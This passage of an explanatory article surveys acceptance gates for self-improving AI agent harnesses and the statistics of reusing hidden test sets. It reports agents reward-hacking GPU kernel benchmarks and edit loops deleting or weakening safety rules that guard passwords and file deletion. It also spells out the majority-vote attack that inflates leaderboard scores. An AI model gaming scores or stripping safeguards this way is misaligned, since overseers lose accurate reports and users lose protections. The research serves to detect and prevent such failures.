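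The harnesses' contents suggest why. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method, which first tells the agent that its file will be graded against a strict item-by-item rubric, then lists what legal graders look for, such as the controlling rule and the severity of each problem. TTHE had added about 8,500 words of instructions, including roughly 1,000 that apply only to marked-up versions of a source document. None of this names a particular task, and much of it is sensible advice for legal work. But on a benchmark without marked-up documents, those 1,000 words only take up space in every prompt. RRSI had accepted just four edits in 20 rounds. They make the agent reread its finished file and look for general faults, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from the output.

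### How RRSI restrains the search

With no gate set, RRSI relies on restrictions to keep the search from fitting the visible tasks too closely.

A *leakage critic*, another language model, reads each proposed code change before it is scored. It rejects changes that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Screening comes first so that a leaking change can't earn a high score and become something later proposals might imitate. The critic may matter less than its name suggests, since it rejected only one of the 38 candidates it screened in the coding run, and it did so because the proposer had misdescribed which part of the harness it changed, rather than for leakage.

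An *edit budget* limits how many separate edits a candidate can combine. In round t of T, the limit is

b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

rounded to a whole number. In the legal run it fell from three edits at the start to two halfway through and one at the end. A candidate with a dozen edits has more ways to match the quirks of the visible tasks, and if its score rises, nobody can tell which edit was responsible. RRSI also keeps a record of every edit it has tested, so that the proposer doesn't keep returning to ideas that failed. If progress stalls for three rounds, it reserves one of the two candidates in each round for parts of the harness that it has not yet tried to change.

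The *noise band*, δ, is the amount by which scores differ when the unchanged starting harness is run repeatedly. For the legal tasks it was 0.4 percentage points, or 60 of about 14,100 graded criteria. No candidate may score more than δ below the best score so far. Without this limit, the harness could get steadily worse through a series of losses, each small enough to look like chance.

The *cost rule* applies to candidates that gain more than δ. If ΔS is the gain as a fraction and ΔC the relative increase in tokens (the units of text the model processes), the candidate must satisfy

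ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ · ΔS.

With the legal run's values of 0.10 and 35.4, a candidate that gains one percentage point may use about 45% more tokens. If a candidate's gain is within the noise band, RRSI judges it mainly on whether it saves tokens or introduces a new kind of component, although a small score gain can count a little in some runs. In the first round of the coding run, two candidates each added a reminder for the agent to check its work before finishing. One gained 3.9 points and used 130% more tokens, and RRSI accepted it because a gain that large permits up to 185% more. The other gained 1.7 points, which was within the noise band, and used 26% more tokens, so RRSI rejected it.

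Finally, *pruning* marks parts of the harness for deletion if recent edits to them have brought no measured gain. In the legal run, "recent" meant the last four rounds.

Xia and colleagues then repeated the legal experiment without some of the restrictions. Removing the restrictions on proposals lowered the average on the three other benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.9, and removing those on acceptance lowered it to 41.0. Removing both raised the visible score to 92.8, the highest in this comparison, but lowered the average on the other benchmarks to 40.3, barely above the starting harness's 39.7. Scores on the hidden legal tasks stayed between 88.7 and 89.2. Because the experiment removed restrictions in groups, it cannot show how much the critic, the noise band or the cost rule each contributed.

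### How far to trust the result

A second run of RRSI reached 43.7 on the other benchmarks, so the first result was probably not luck. The paper reports no repeat runs for the four competing methods. TTHE adapts a harness to the tasks at hand, so poor transfer counts less against it.

The other benchmarks were not entirely independent of the legal one, because Gemini 3.5 Flash graded both the legal tasks and APEX-Agents and supplied half of the JobBench grade. A harness fitted to this model's grading could have gained on all three. But Gemini 3.5 Flash was not on GDPval's grading panel, and RRSI gained 3.5 points there. In a separate experiment on engineering design, where simulators do the grading, RRSI gained 4.3 points on a benchmark not used in the search. In coding, its gain on an outside benchmark was smaller, at 1.8 points.

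RRSI's harness also used 55% more tokens than the starting one, and the researchers did not give the starting harness the same extra computing. The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain, since the unrestricted search used even more and gained only 0.6 points.

A different team, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), obtained a less favourable result in *TransHarness*. They used four methods to improve a coding harness on 100 programming tasks from one benchmark, then tested the results on 113 tasks from another. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the first benchmark but lost 4.1 on the second. RRSI gained 0.3 points on the second, or one more success in 339 attempts. But none of RRSI's candidates had passed its acceptance rule, so RRSI itself would have kept the starting harness. The team instead tested the candidate with the highest visible score. The team's own method gained 3.2 points,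 with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so this experiment does not establish that it works better either.

Their experiment also suggests that a more varied set of visible tasks helps. Harnesses that their method built from 25 or 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points lower than the starting harness on the second benchmark, while those built from 75 or 100 tasks scored higher.

### AIDE² and private scores

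RRSI uses distant cases only to report results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that makes its decisions using the hidden cases closest to the visible ones. It comes from Weco AI, the company behind the search method AIDE. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a program for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle. The agent sees a public score for each version of the program and submits one version at the end. The system scores that submission on private data for the same task, and the agent's grade is its average score over all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the grade rises. Every version of the research agent gets the same budget in dollars, so none can get a higher grade by spending more.

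This arrangement favours research agents whose programs work beyond the public data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores, so a loop that selected on those scores could have kept them. Some may have been rejected by chance, because the private grades are noisy too.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept 7, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted rewrites were fairly general. The starting agent always worked on its best program and put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent kept several strategies going and used short summaries, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

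Srikanth and colleagues measured the improvement on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four, and the table gives standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
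| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench but within the noise on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. These three benchmarks share no tasks with those the loop used for selection, but the kinds of task are similar. Only the fourth test, weather forecasting, covered a new subject, and it had one task with three runs per agent. The final agent found a good solution in all three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable one in at most one run.

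The version from step 47 did about as well as the final version, from step 85, on every benchmark except ALE-Bench, where the later rewrites helped.

### The fall in reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also had the agents write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The loop had never used this kind of task. The agents tried to make each kernel fast in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into the code that trains three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in the isolated test but then lost over half of its speedup in training or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were 38 combinations of kernel and network, so the drop from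 55% to 32% was from 21 cases to 12.

As with SpecBench, a gap between the two scores can appear without gaming, because a kernel can work well alone and still slow down inside a larger program. The rate also counts only kernels that were faster in isolation, so an agent that sped up fewer kernels could get a lower rate without being more reliable.

The researchers call the fall in reward hacking emergent because the loop never measured it. But the loop did select agents whose work carried over from public to private data, which makes the fall less surprising. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will determine the score. The researchers did not test which of the rewrites lowered the rate.

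All five authors work at Weco, which has a commercial interest in AIDE and built the human-engineered agent in the comparison. The main result comes from a single run. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, and the paper reports outside tests only for agents from the main run. Part of the rise in the grade may not reflect better research, because one task's scoring script failed all of its test cases whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch for this fault.

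### What distance costs

A distant test can also reject a change that would have been useful. Xia, Wang and colleagues provide a simple way to see this. The effect of a change on any set of cases is

a · v,

where a is the share of cases in which the change makes the system act differently, and v is its average effect on those cases.

Suppose the shop's rule about damaged goods affects 10% of its requests and raises the pass rate on those by 60 points, for an overall gain of 6 points. At a bookshop where only 1% of requests concern damage, the same rule gains 0.6 points, which a test on 100 requests could not distinguish from zero. If the engineers required a clear gain at the bookshop, they would probably throw away a good rule. If the rule lowered the pass rate there because the bookshop has a different refund policy, they should reject it for the bookshop but keep it for the original shop.

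Meta-Harness scored 2.5 points higher than RRSI on the visible legal tasks, but the two tied on the hidden legal tasks. The extra points didn't carry over even to other legal work, so RRSI's lower visible score is not an example of the drawback described above. A hidden set that differs from the visible cases as much as the intended use does can show whether a local gain is real.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) provides better evidence that gains specific to one benchmark can be real. Its system stores general improvements separately from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on other benchmarks. On SecRepoBench, a coding benchmark, the starting harness scored 46.7. General improvements learned on a different benchmark raised this to 70.0, and a harness evolved on SecRepoBench itself reached 76.7. General changes were therefore enough for most of the improvement, but a developer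 who cared only about tasks like these would have given up 6.7 points by accepting nothing else. Storing the two kinds separately lets the developer keep both, provided the system can identify which tasks the specific improvements apply to.

Another approach is to make the visible cases more varied. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work for all of them. Variety doesn't always force the system to find general methods. In Huang, Yang and colleagues' *Evo-Bench* (2026), the visible and hidden tasks came from the same five benchmarks. The harness with the highest overall score, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted tasks by type and applied separate rules to each type, including different procedures for two benchmarks of office work. Such sorting helps on hidden tasks from those five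 benchmarks, but tasks from a sixth might not fit any of the categories.

How different the hidden cases should be depends mainly on where the system will be used. If the shop will only receive requests through its web form, relying on the ticked reason is a real improvement, and hidden form requests are the right test. If it plans to answer emails, it should hold out emails. A company selling the agent to many shops should hold out all the cases from some shops. Developers who expect to replace the underlying model can test the harness with another model, as *HarnessCompass* (2026) did. In that paper, a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.0% to 73.8%.

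Xia, Wang and colleagues measure distance by comparing how common each subject is in two sets of tasks. If p(z) and q(z) are the shares of subject z in the two sets, the distance is

½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|,

which is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for sets with no subject in common. Their separate set of visible tasks was at a distance of 0.70 from the coding tasks used for the final test, compared with 0.13 for visible tasks from the same benchmark. The measure ignores format and grading, however. If the shop's customers complained about the same things by email as on the web form, the distance would be zero, even though the agent that relied on ticked boxes would fail.

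Developers can vary how much the hidden cases differ from the visible ones, depending on what the cases are for. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) accepts changes according to their accuracy on hidden validation examples, then reports the final harness's results on the visible examples, on unseen examples from the same dataset and on other datasets. The search can therefore keep a change that helps only on the original dataset, and users who plan to apply the harness elsewhere can see from the other datasets whether the gains carry over.

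## Acceptance rules that forbid regressions

An edit can raise the average score and still break things that worked before. On the appliance shop's second pile of 100 requests, the old prompt passed 61 and the edited one passed 65. The edit fixed five requests and broke one, the request from the customer who asked about a kettle's cord and got a lid. An edit that fixed 24 requests and broke 20 would also have scored 65. A greedy rule treats the two edits alike, but the second would give wrong answers to 20 customers whom the old prompt answered correctly.

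Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how often accepted edits break cases the agent had already solved. Their loop rewrites an agent's instructions and, in its basic version, keeps any edit that raises the average score on a validation set. Across five benchmarks and four models, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of previously solved cases. Some of this is probably chance, because a model that solves a case once may fail it on the next run without any edit.

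### Discordant pairs

To find such breaks, the engineers have to run the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases and compare the results case by case. A *discordant pair* is a case that exactly one version gets right, which is a win if that version is the candidate and a loss if it is the incumbent. Cases that both pass or both fail give no information about which version is better. The shop has five wins, one loss and 94 uninformative cases.

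Using the same cases also makes the comparison more precise, because an easy request helps both versions. With w wins and l losses among n cases, the gain is (w − l)/n, and its standard error is about

√(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n.

For the shop, that is a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2.4 points. If the engineers had tested each prompt on a separate set of 100 requests, the standard error would have been 6.8 points.

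The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test in 1947 that uses only the discordant pairs. If an edit makes no real difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a win or a loss. The chance of at least five wins in six pairs is then 7/64, or 11%, so the shop's result could easily be luck. For the edit with 24 wins and 20 losses, the chance of a result at least that good is about a third. Eight wins and no losses would happen by luck only 0.4% of the time.

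### Self-Harness: neither total may fall

Self-Harness accepts an edit if neither the visible nor the hidden score falls and at least one rises, so an edit that gains ten visible passes but loses one hidden pass fails. Zhang and colleagues compare total passes over two attempts per task instead of discordant pairs, so an edit that fixes five hidden tasks and breaks five others doesn't count as a regression. If several compatible edits pass in the same round, the system merges them. The published algorithm doesn't test the merged harness against the old one, so two edits that work separately could still conflict.

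Suppose an edit is useless, and random variation between runs produces eight discordant pairs in each split, each equally likely to be a win or a loss. A split's total stays the same if exactly four of the eight are wins, which has probability 70/256, or 0.273. Otherwise the total is equally likely to rise or fall, so the chance that it doesn't fall is 0.637. The chance that neither split's total falls is 0.637² = 0.405. Subtracting the 0.273² = 0.075 chance that both stay the same leaves 0.331, so the useless edit passes about 33% of the time.

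More tasks help surprisingly little. If t is the chance that a split's total stays the same, a useless edit passes with probability

((1 + t)/2)² − t².

This probability is never more than a third, but it is still a quarter with very large splits, where ties are rare. The rule checks only the direction of each change, so passing it by chance is then like getting heads on two coin tosses.

### GRASP: more repairs than regressions

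*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil et al., 2026) counts repairs and regressions separately. The system edits a small library of written instructions, called skills, for agents that work with electronic health records. After every 48 tasks, a model groups the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits. The system tests each edit on a *balanced probe* of up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent failed and half of which it passed.

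The system also runs the current library on the probe again, because old results are a misleading baseline. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of passing each of the 18 tasks it failed before. It will then pass three or four of them on a second run without any edit, and a useless candidate would get credit for those repairs. Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the current library now passes, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F and R are the same counts for the candidate. The system accepts the candidate only if

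(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The first condition requires a net improvement, and the second forbids regressions beyond the baseline. If several candidates qualify, the system applies the best one.

The second condition is necessary because the probe is balanced. If the agent passes 90% of its tasks overall, the 18 passed tasks in the probe represent 90% of its work and the 18 failed ones only 10%. An edit that repairs three tasks and breaks one satisfies the first condition, but in ordinary use it gains about 1.7 percentage points (10% × 3/18) and loses 5 (90% × 1/18).

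The second condition limits how many tasks can regress, but not which ones. If the current library fails two previously passed tasks on the second run, a candidate that fails two different ones still meets the condition.

### PACE: betting on the pairs

*PACE* treats each discordant pair as a bet. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and runs both versions on one case after another, ignoring cases where they agree. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The system accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

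Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs 10 wins, because 0.5 × 1.5⁹ is 19.2, just short of the threshold. With two losses it needs 11 wins, and with three it needs 13.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%. The bet is fair for such an edit because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the average wealth stays at 1 however long the test runs. If more than one useless edit in 20 reached a wealth of 20, the average would be above 1. This holds at every point in the test, so the system can check the wealth after each case and stop early.

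The 5% applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could accept about five of them. The guarantee also doesn't account for how a gate set becomes less reliable when later candidates depend on earlier results.

### How often each rule is wrong

The table gives the chance that each rule accepts an edit when there are 16 independent discordant pairs. The pairs are divided equally between the two splits for Self-Harness and between the two halves of the probe for GRASP. A harmful edit wins 30% of its discordant pairs, a useless one 50% and a helpful one 70%.

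| Rule | Harmful edit | Useless edit | Helpful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, on the total | 2.6% | 40% | 93% |
| Self-Harness | 1.9% | 33% | 87% |
| GRASP | 2.2% | 37% | 90% |
| PACE | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 29% |

All four rules reject nearly all clearly harmful edits, so even a greedy loop can make progress if its proposer has good ideas. The rules differ mainly in how they treat useless edits, where Self-Harness and GRASP are only slightly stricter than the greedy rule. GRASP is much stricter with an agent that gives the same result every time. If the library hasn't changed since such an agent first ran the probe tasks, R₀ is zero, and one broken task is enough to reject an edit.

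### What strictness costs

PACE would reject more than two-thirds of the helpful edits in the table. It would also reject the shop's edit, whose five wins and one loss bring the wealth to only 3.8. If wins and losses continued at the same rate, the test would need about 225 requests to accept it. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, so with 40 cases it cannot accept an edit that gains less than 20 points on those cases.

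*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measures how often a strict gate rejects real improvements. A gate that applies McNemar's test to batches of 40 tasks accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for a greedy gate. Raising the accepted risk of error from 5% to 20% increased the strict gate's acceptance rate for that edit to 54%, but the looser gate also accepted 17% of the edits that deleted a safety rule while another rule still prevented the harm.

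One experiment in *PACE* offered the loop an edit worth about 18 points. The betting rule gained 14 of them on average and accepted no useless edits. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. The paper advises against using the betting rule where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than accepting a bad edit.

A rule that forbids any regression rejects even more good edits when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent passes 90 cases, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing on any given run. The chance that all 90 pass again is 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%. A rule that requires every one of them to pass would therefore reject an edit about 84% of the time, even if the edit made no case more likely to fail.

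*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports this problem in a loop that repairs a system for credit decisions. Its gate tolerated a regression of at most 0.005. The correct repair changed the output for many cases, and random execution errors made enough of those outputs wrong to exceed the limit. The gate rejected the correct repair 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. With a tolerance of 0.010, all ten recovered. The gate let no harmful change through at either setting. The paper suggests scaling the tolerance to the noise expected on the cases a candidate changes.

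### How many cases a gate needs

Software teams faced this trade-off before language models began editing their own harnesses. In continuous integration, a server automatically tests every change to a program. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts the practice to models whose accuracy can only be estimated. A user writes a condition, such as "the new model must be at least two points more accurate than the old one", and chooses a margin of error and a confidence level. The system then calculates how many test cases it needs.

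Measuring one model's accuracy to within one point, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 46,000 labelled cases under Hoeffding's inequality. About 21,900 cases are enough to compare two models whose predictions differ on at most 10% of cases. People need to label only the roughly 2,190 cases on which the predictions differ, since the others cannot affect the comparison. Renggli and colleagues estimate that one person could label them in about three hours.

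The user also decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the confidence interval includes the required gain, one mode rejects the change to avoid false acceptances, and the other accepts it to avoid false rejections. The number of cases needed also depends on how many tests are planned. For 32 tests with the same one-point margin, the system requires about 29,000 cases if the developers never learn the results, and 67,000 if they learn after each test whether the model passed. Once the planned tests are used up, an alarm signals that new cases are needed.

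Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text, using 5,509 test items. For two of their three conditions, the simple bound would have required more than 44,000 items. The eighth model scored best in the developers' own evaluation, but the system kept the seventh under all three conditions, and the seventh was also more accurate on the test items.

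### What the gates achieved

*PACE* compared acceptance rules on agents that used Qwen2.5 models with at most three billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In its controlled runs, each agent's prompt contained one harmful instruction. Removing it brought a large gain, while most of the other proposed edits made no difference. Edits were accepted or rejected under each rule based on results from 40 mathematics problems, and each accepted edit was then tested on 120 separate problems to see whether it had really helped.

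The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules reached the same final accuracy. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points on average and the greedy rule gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much across five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

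A paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as betting in these runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring strong paired evidence. Betting also allows early stopping, which reduced the number of evaluations by about 18% compared with the greedy rule.

In a second set of runs, the agents' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. One independent researcher wrote the paper and tested only prompt edits and only one family of models.

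GRASP was tested on larger models, with a final test set that played no part in the search. On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks with health records, it raised the success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%. The best of five other self-improvement methods reached 67.8%. Four other models gained 17.2 to 40.3 points. On the benchmark's second version, gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.1% to 76.9%, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 did no better with GRASP than with the best other method. Both versions check whether agents follow the record system's rules and don't measure whether patients get better care.

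Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version of GRASP | Success rate on MedAgentBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| No limit on regressions | 81.8% |
| Counting repairs only | 80.2% |
| Same probe runs, but the proposer chooses the edit | 70.8% |
| No gate, four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |

Without the gate, and with one proposal at a time, the skills did not improve on the 40.6% that the agent scored without any skills. Running the probe but ignoring its results didn't help much either, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The benefit of the limit on regressions is less certain than that of the gate as a whole, because it was measured over three runs and the difference was smaller. Testing also takes a lot of computation, since each batch of 48 tasks needed another 411 runs on the probe.

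The gate alone was not enough. When Moll and colleagues added it to the five other methods, each improved by 1.6 to 15 points on familiar types of task, but on average they did not improve on new types. Moll and colleagues attribute GRASP's advantage on new types to its small library, in which the model can change or delete old advice as well as add to it.

Self-Harness improved results in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, but these gains are not a final test because it used the hidden split to help choose its edits. The gains on the hidden split also varied greatly. The model GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 hidden tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, which is far too much to be luck. On 33 hidden software repairs, it rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts.

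SAGE combines a paired test with an explicit limit on losses. It requires w − λl to be positive, where w is the number of wins, l the number of losses and λ the number of wins needed to make up for one loss. At that exchange rate, the wins must also exceed the losses by more than chance would plausibly explain, and the edit may break only a limited share of the cases already solved. Compared with the greedy rule, this lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. Wang and colleagues also report a higher final score in all 20, which is better evidence than the lower regression rate because a gate that rejected every edit would cause no regressions.

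*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compares methods that give an agent written advice based on its past attempts, and shows that a loop without a gate can make the agent much worse. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base agent scored 0.43. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it works and never tests them on held-out tasks, the score was 0.14. Every piece of advice written by the researchers' own system, RSEA, lowered the score on its validation tasks, so RSEA returned the base agent unchanged. That agent scored 0.44 when measured again.

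Omitting the gate does not always hurt performance. Another ungated method had the best WebShop score, 0.46, and Dynamic Cheatsheet slightly outscored RSEA on the household game ALFWorld. When Nguyen and colleagues chose RSEA's advice by its score on the tasks used to write it, RSEA solved 100% of those tasks but 66.7% of the test tasks, so the first score was inflated by about 33 points. With the held-out gate, RSEA solved 67.3% of the test tasks, a gain of only 0.6 points. In these experiments, the gate was mainly useful as protection against a bad result like the one on WebShop.

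### Many small losses

A tolerance that makes sense for one decision can cause a slow decline over many. Suppose the shop's engineers accept any prompt that scores no more than one point below the incumbent, because smaller differences are mostly noise. A candidate scores 64 against the incumbent's 65, and they accept it. The next one scores 63, and they accept that too. After ten such rounds, the agent is down to 55, although no single step broke the rule.

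The remedy, which RRSI's noise band uses, is to compare each candidate with the best past version instead of the latest one. With a one-point tolerance and a best score of 65, the gate rejects everything below 64, so the total measured loss can never exceed one point.

RSEA goes further by keeping two versions of the agent. A candidate replaces the *working version* whenever it does at least as well on the validation tasks, so the search can move through equally good versions to reach a better one. A candidate replaces the *best version* only when it beats the highest validation score so far, and the system returns the best version at the end. The returned version therefore never has a lower validation score than the base agent, though it can still do worse on new tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found that it did worse on two of their four benchmarks, by one task each.

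Anchoring to the best past score has a weakness, because that score is probably too high. If a prompt with a true pass rate of 65% once scored 70% by luck, a gate anchored to that score with a one-point tolerance will usually reject a new prompt with a true rate of 67%. Rerunning the best version alongside each candidate, on the same cases, avoids this problem but requires more runs.

A rule that rejects any drop in score can still keep accepting changes that achieve little or nothing. In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) describes a loop that accepted any change to a question-answering agent that did not lower its score on 100 hidden questions. In one run it accepted six changes, one of which raised the score by 9 points over the previous version. Of the last two, one fixed five questions and broke five, and the other fixed seven and broke six. The final agent was only 1 point better than the original.

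The gains reported for the separate steps add up to far more than that 1 point. Nakajima attributes the difference to later edits that reworked questions earlier edits had already addressed. Noise in the repeated measurements may also have contributed. Nakajima proposes a higher threshold and a rule that stops the loop when gains level off, but tests neither.

### Safeguards that the score cannot see

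Some losses don't show up in any comparison of scores. In a study by So and colleagues, an agent's notes sometimes contained another user's password. Four written rules told the agent how to avoid misusing such passwords, and with the model they used, either of two of those rules was enough alone. Deleting one of the two therefore had almost no measurable effect, but it left the agent with less protection if another rule failed.

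In their experiments, each round proposed deleting one rule. A greedy gate accepted 48% of the deletions and a gate based on the Self-Harness rule accepted 44%, close to the rates calculated above for useless edits. A gate that used McNemar's test accepted 4%. After eight rounds, five of six greedy loops had lost their protection, compared with two of six under the Self-Harness rule and none under McNemar's test.

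The paired test offered less protection when a safety rule got in the way of the agent's work. In a second environment, the agent had to ask an owner before deleting files, and some owners never replied. Removing that rule raised the success rate, so the gain a statistical gate detected was real. At one level of interference, gates with batches of 20 tasks kept all six loops safe, while gates with batches of 40 let all six become unsafe, because the larger batches gave enough evidence of the gain.

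Because So and colleagues planted these deletions, the results do not show how often ordinary proposers would suggest them. They tested two remedies. The first puts safety rules outside the text that the loop may edit. The second is a gate that accepts a candidate only if it stays safe after any one safeguard is removed. With the second remedy, none of the six password loops lost its protection. But when a model could rewrite the rules freely instead of deleting them, the gate let it weaken the wording of one rule in all three runs.

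## What happens when the same hidden cases are used again and again

When a gate tests every candidate on the same hidden cases, its results gradually reveal information about those cases, even if the proposer never reads one. The guarantees for frozen finalists and for PACE's single decisions do not cover the hundredth candidate in such a loop, because the proposer wrote it after learning how the first 99 did.

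### What a score gives away

Suppose the appliance shop has 1,000 hidden requests, and the right answer to each is either refund or no refund. A contractor may submit lists of 1,000 answers and is told only how many are correct. One list gets 612 right. The contractor changes the answer to the first request and submits the list again. If the score rises to 613, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 611, the old one was. By repeating this for each request, the contractor can find every answer in 1,001 submissions without learning anything about when a refund is due.

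A proposer that writes prompts has no such list to edit. But it can learn something about the hidden customers who bought a blue toaster by adding an instruction about blue toasters and checking whether the score changes.

### The majority-vote attack

The contractor can learn much faster by combining submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task at all. In a slightly stronger variant, it works like this:

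1. Submit 100 lists of answers, choosing each answer by tossing a coin.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%. A list with 480 correct answers becomes one with 520.
3. For each request, take the answer that most of the 100 lists now give.

The final list scores about 60% on the hidden requests. Its true accuracy is 50%, because coin tosses contain no information about other customers. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, and scores about 57%.

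The size of the excess follows from the luck in each list. With n cases, a random list's score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points for 1,000 cases, and its average distance from 50% is

γ = 1/√(2πn),

or 1.26 points. After the reversals, each answer therefore has a 51.26% chance of being right. Among k votes on one request, the number of correct votes is on average kγ above half, and its standard deviation is about √k/2. The average is thus 2γ√k standard deviations above the halfway mark. For small values, multiplying this by 1/√(2π), the height of the normal curve at its centre, gives the extra chance that the majority is right:

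2γ√k / √(2π) = √(k/n)/π.

With k = 100 and n = 1,000, this is 10 points. The table compares the attack with keeping the best of the random lists, also for 1,000 cases.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

The vote combines the luck of all the lists, whereas picking a winner benefits only from the luck of one. The attack's error also exceeds the margin guaranteed for finalists frozen in advance. That margin would be 6.4 points for 101 finalists and 1,000 cases, but the score of the attack's 101st list is 10 points too high.

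Blum and Hardt tried their attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score moved far from chance, while the result on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Publishing fewer decimals offers little protection. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but with 4,000 labels the attack works even if every score is off by up to 1.6 percentage points.

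### Overfitting without an attacker

An honest analyst can produce the same effect by using the hidden cases in two steps of an ordinary analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated such an analysis with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

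The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data. The 500 strongest attributes then voted on each label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, and about 50% on fresh data.

Checking each attribute on held-out data would have been harmless if the analyst had scored the final classifier on different cases. Instead, the analyst used the same ones. A loop makes the same mistake when it reports the finished prompt's score on its own gate set.

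### Thresholdout

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), the same group (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) studies how many questions an analyst can answer accurately with n hidden cases. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number can grow exponentially with n. If later questions depend on earlier answers and every answer is an exact average, it grows only in proportion to n. Adding random noise to the answers raises it to roughly n². Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no method that runs in a reasonable time can do much better against every possible analyst.

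Noise helps because it hides individual cases. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group so that the results would hardly change if any one member were replaced. An analyst who receives noisy answers can still learn what is true of customers in general, but learns very little about the particular customers in the hidden set.

*Thresholdout* is a practical method built on this idea. It holds a training set, a hidden set, a threshold such as 4 points, and a budget of times it may reveal overfitting. For each candidate, it does the following:

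1. It computes the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, plus a little noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

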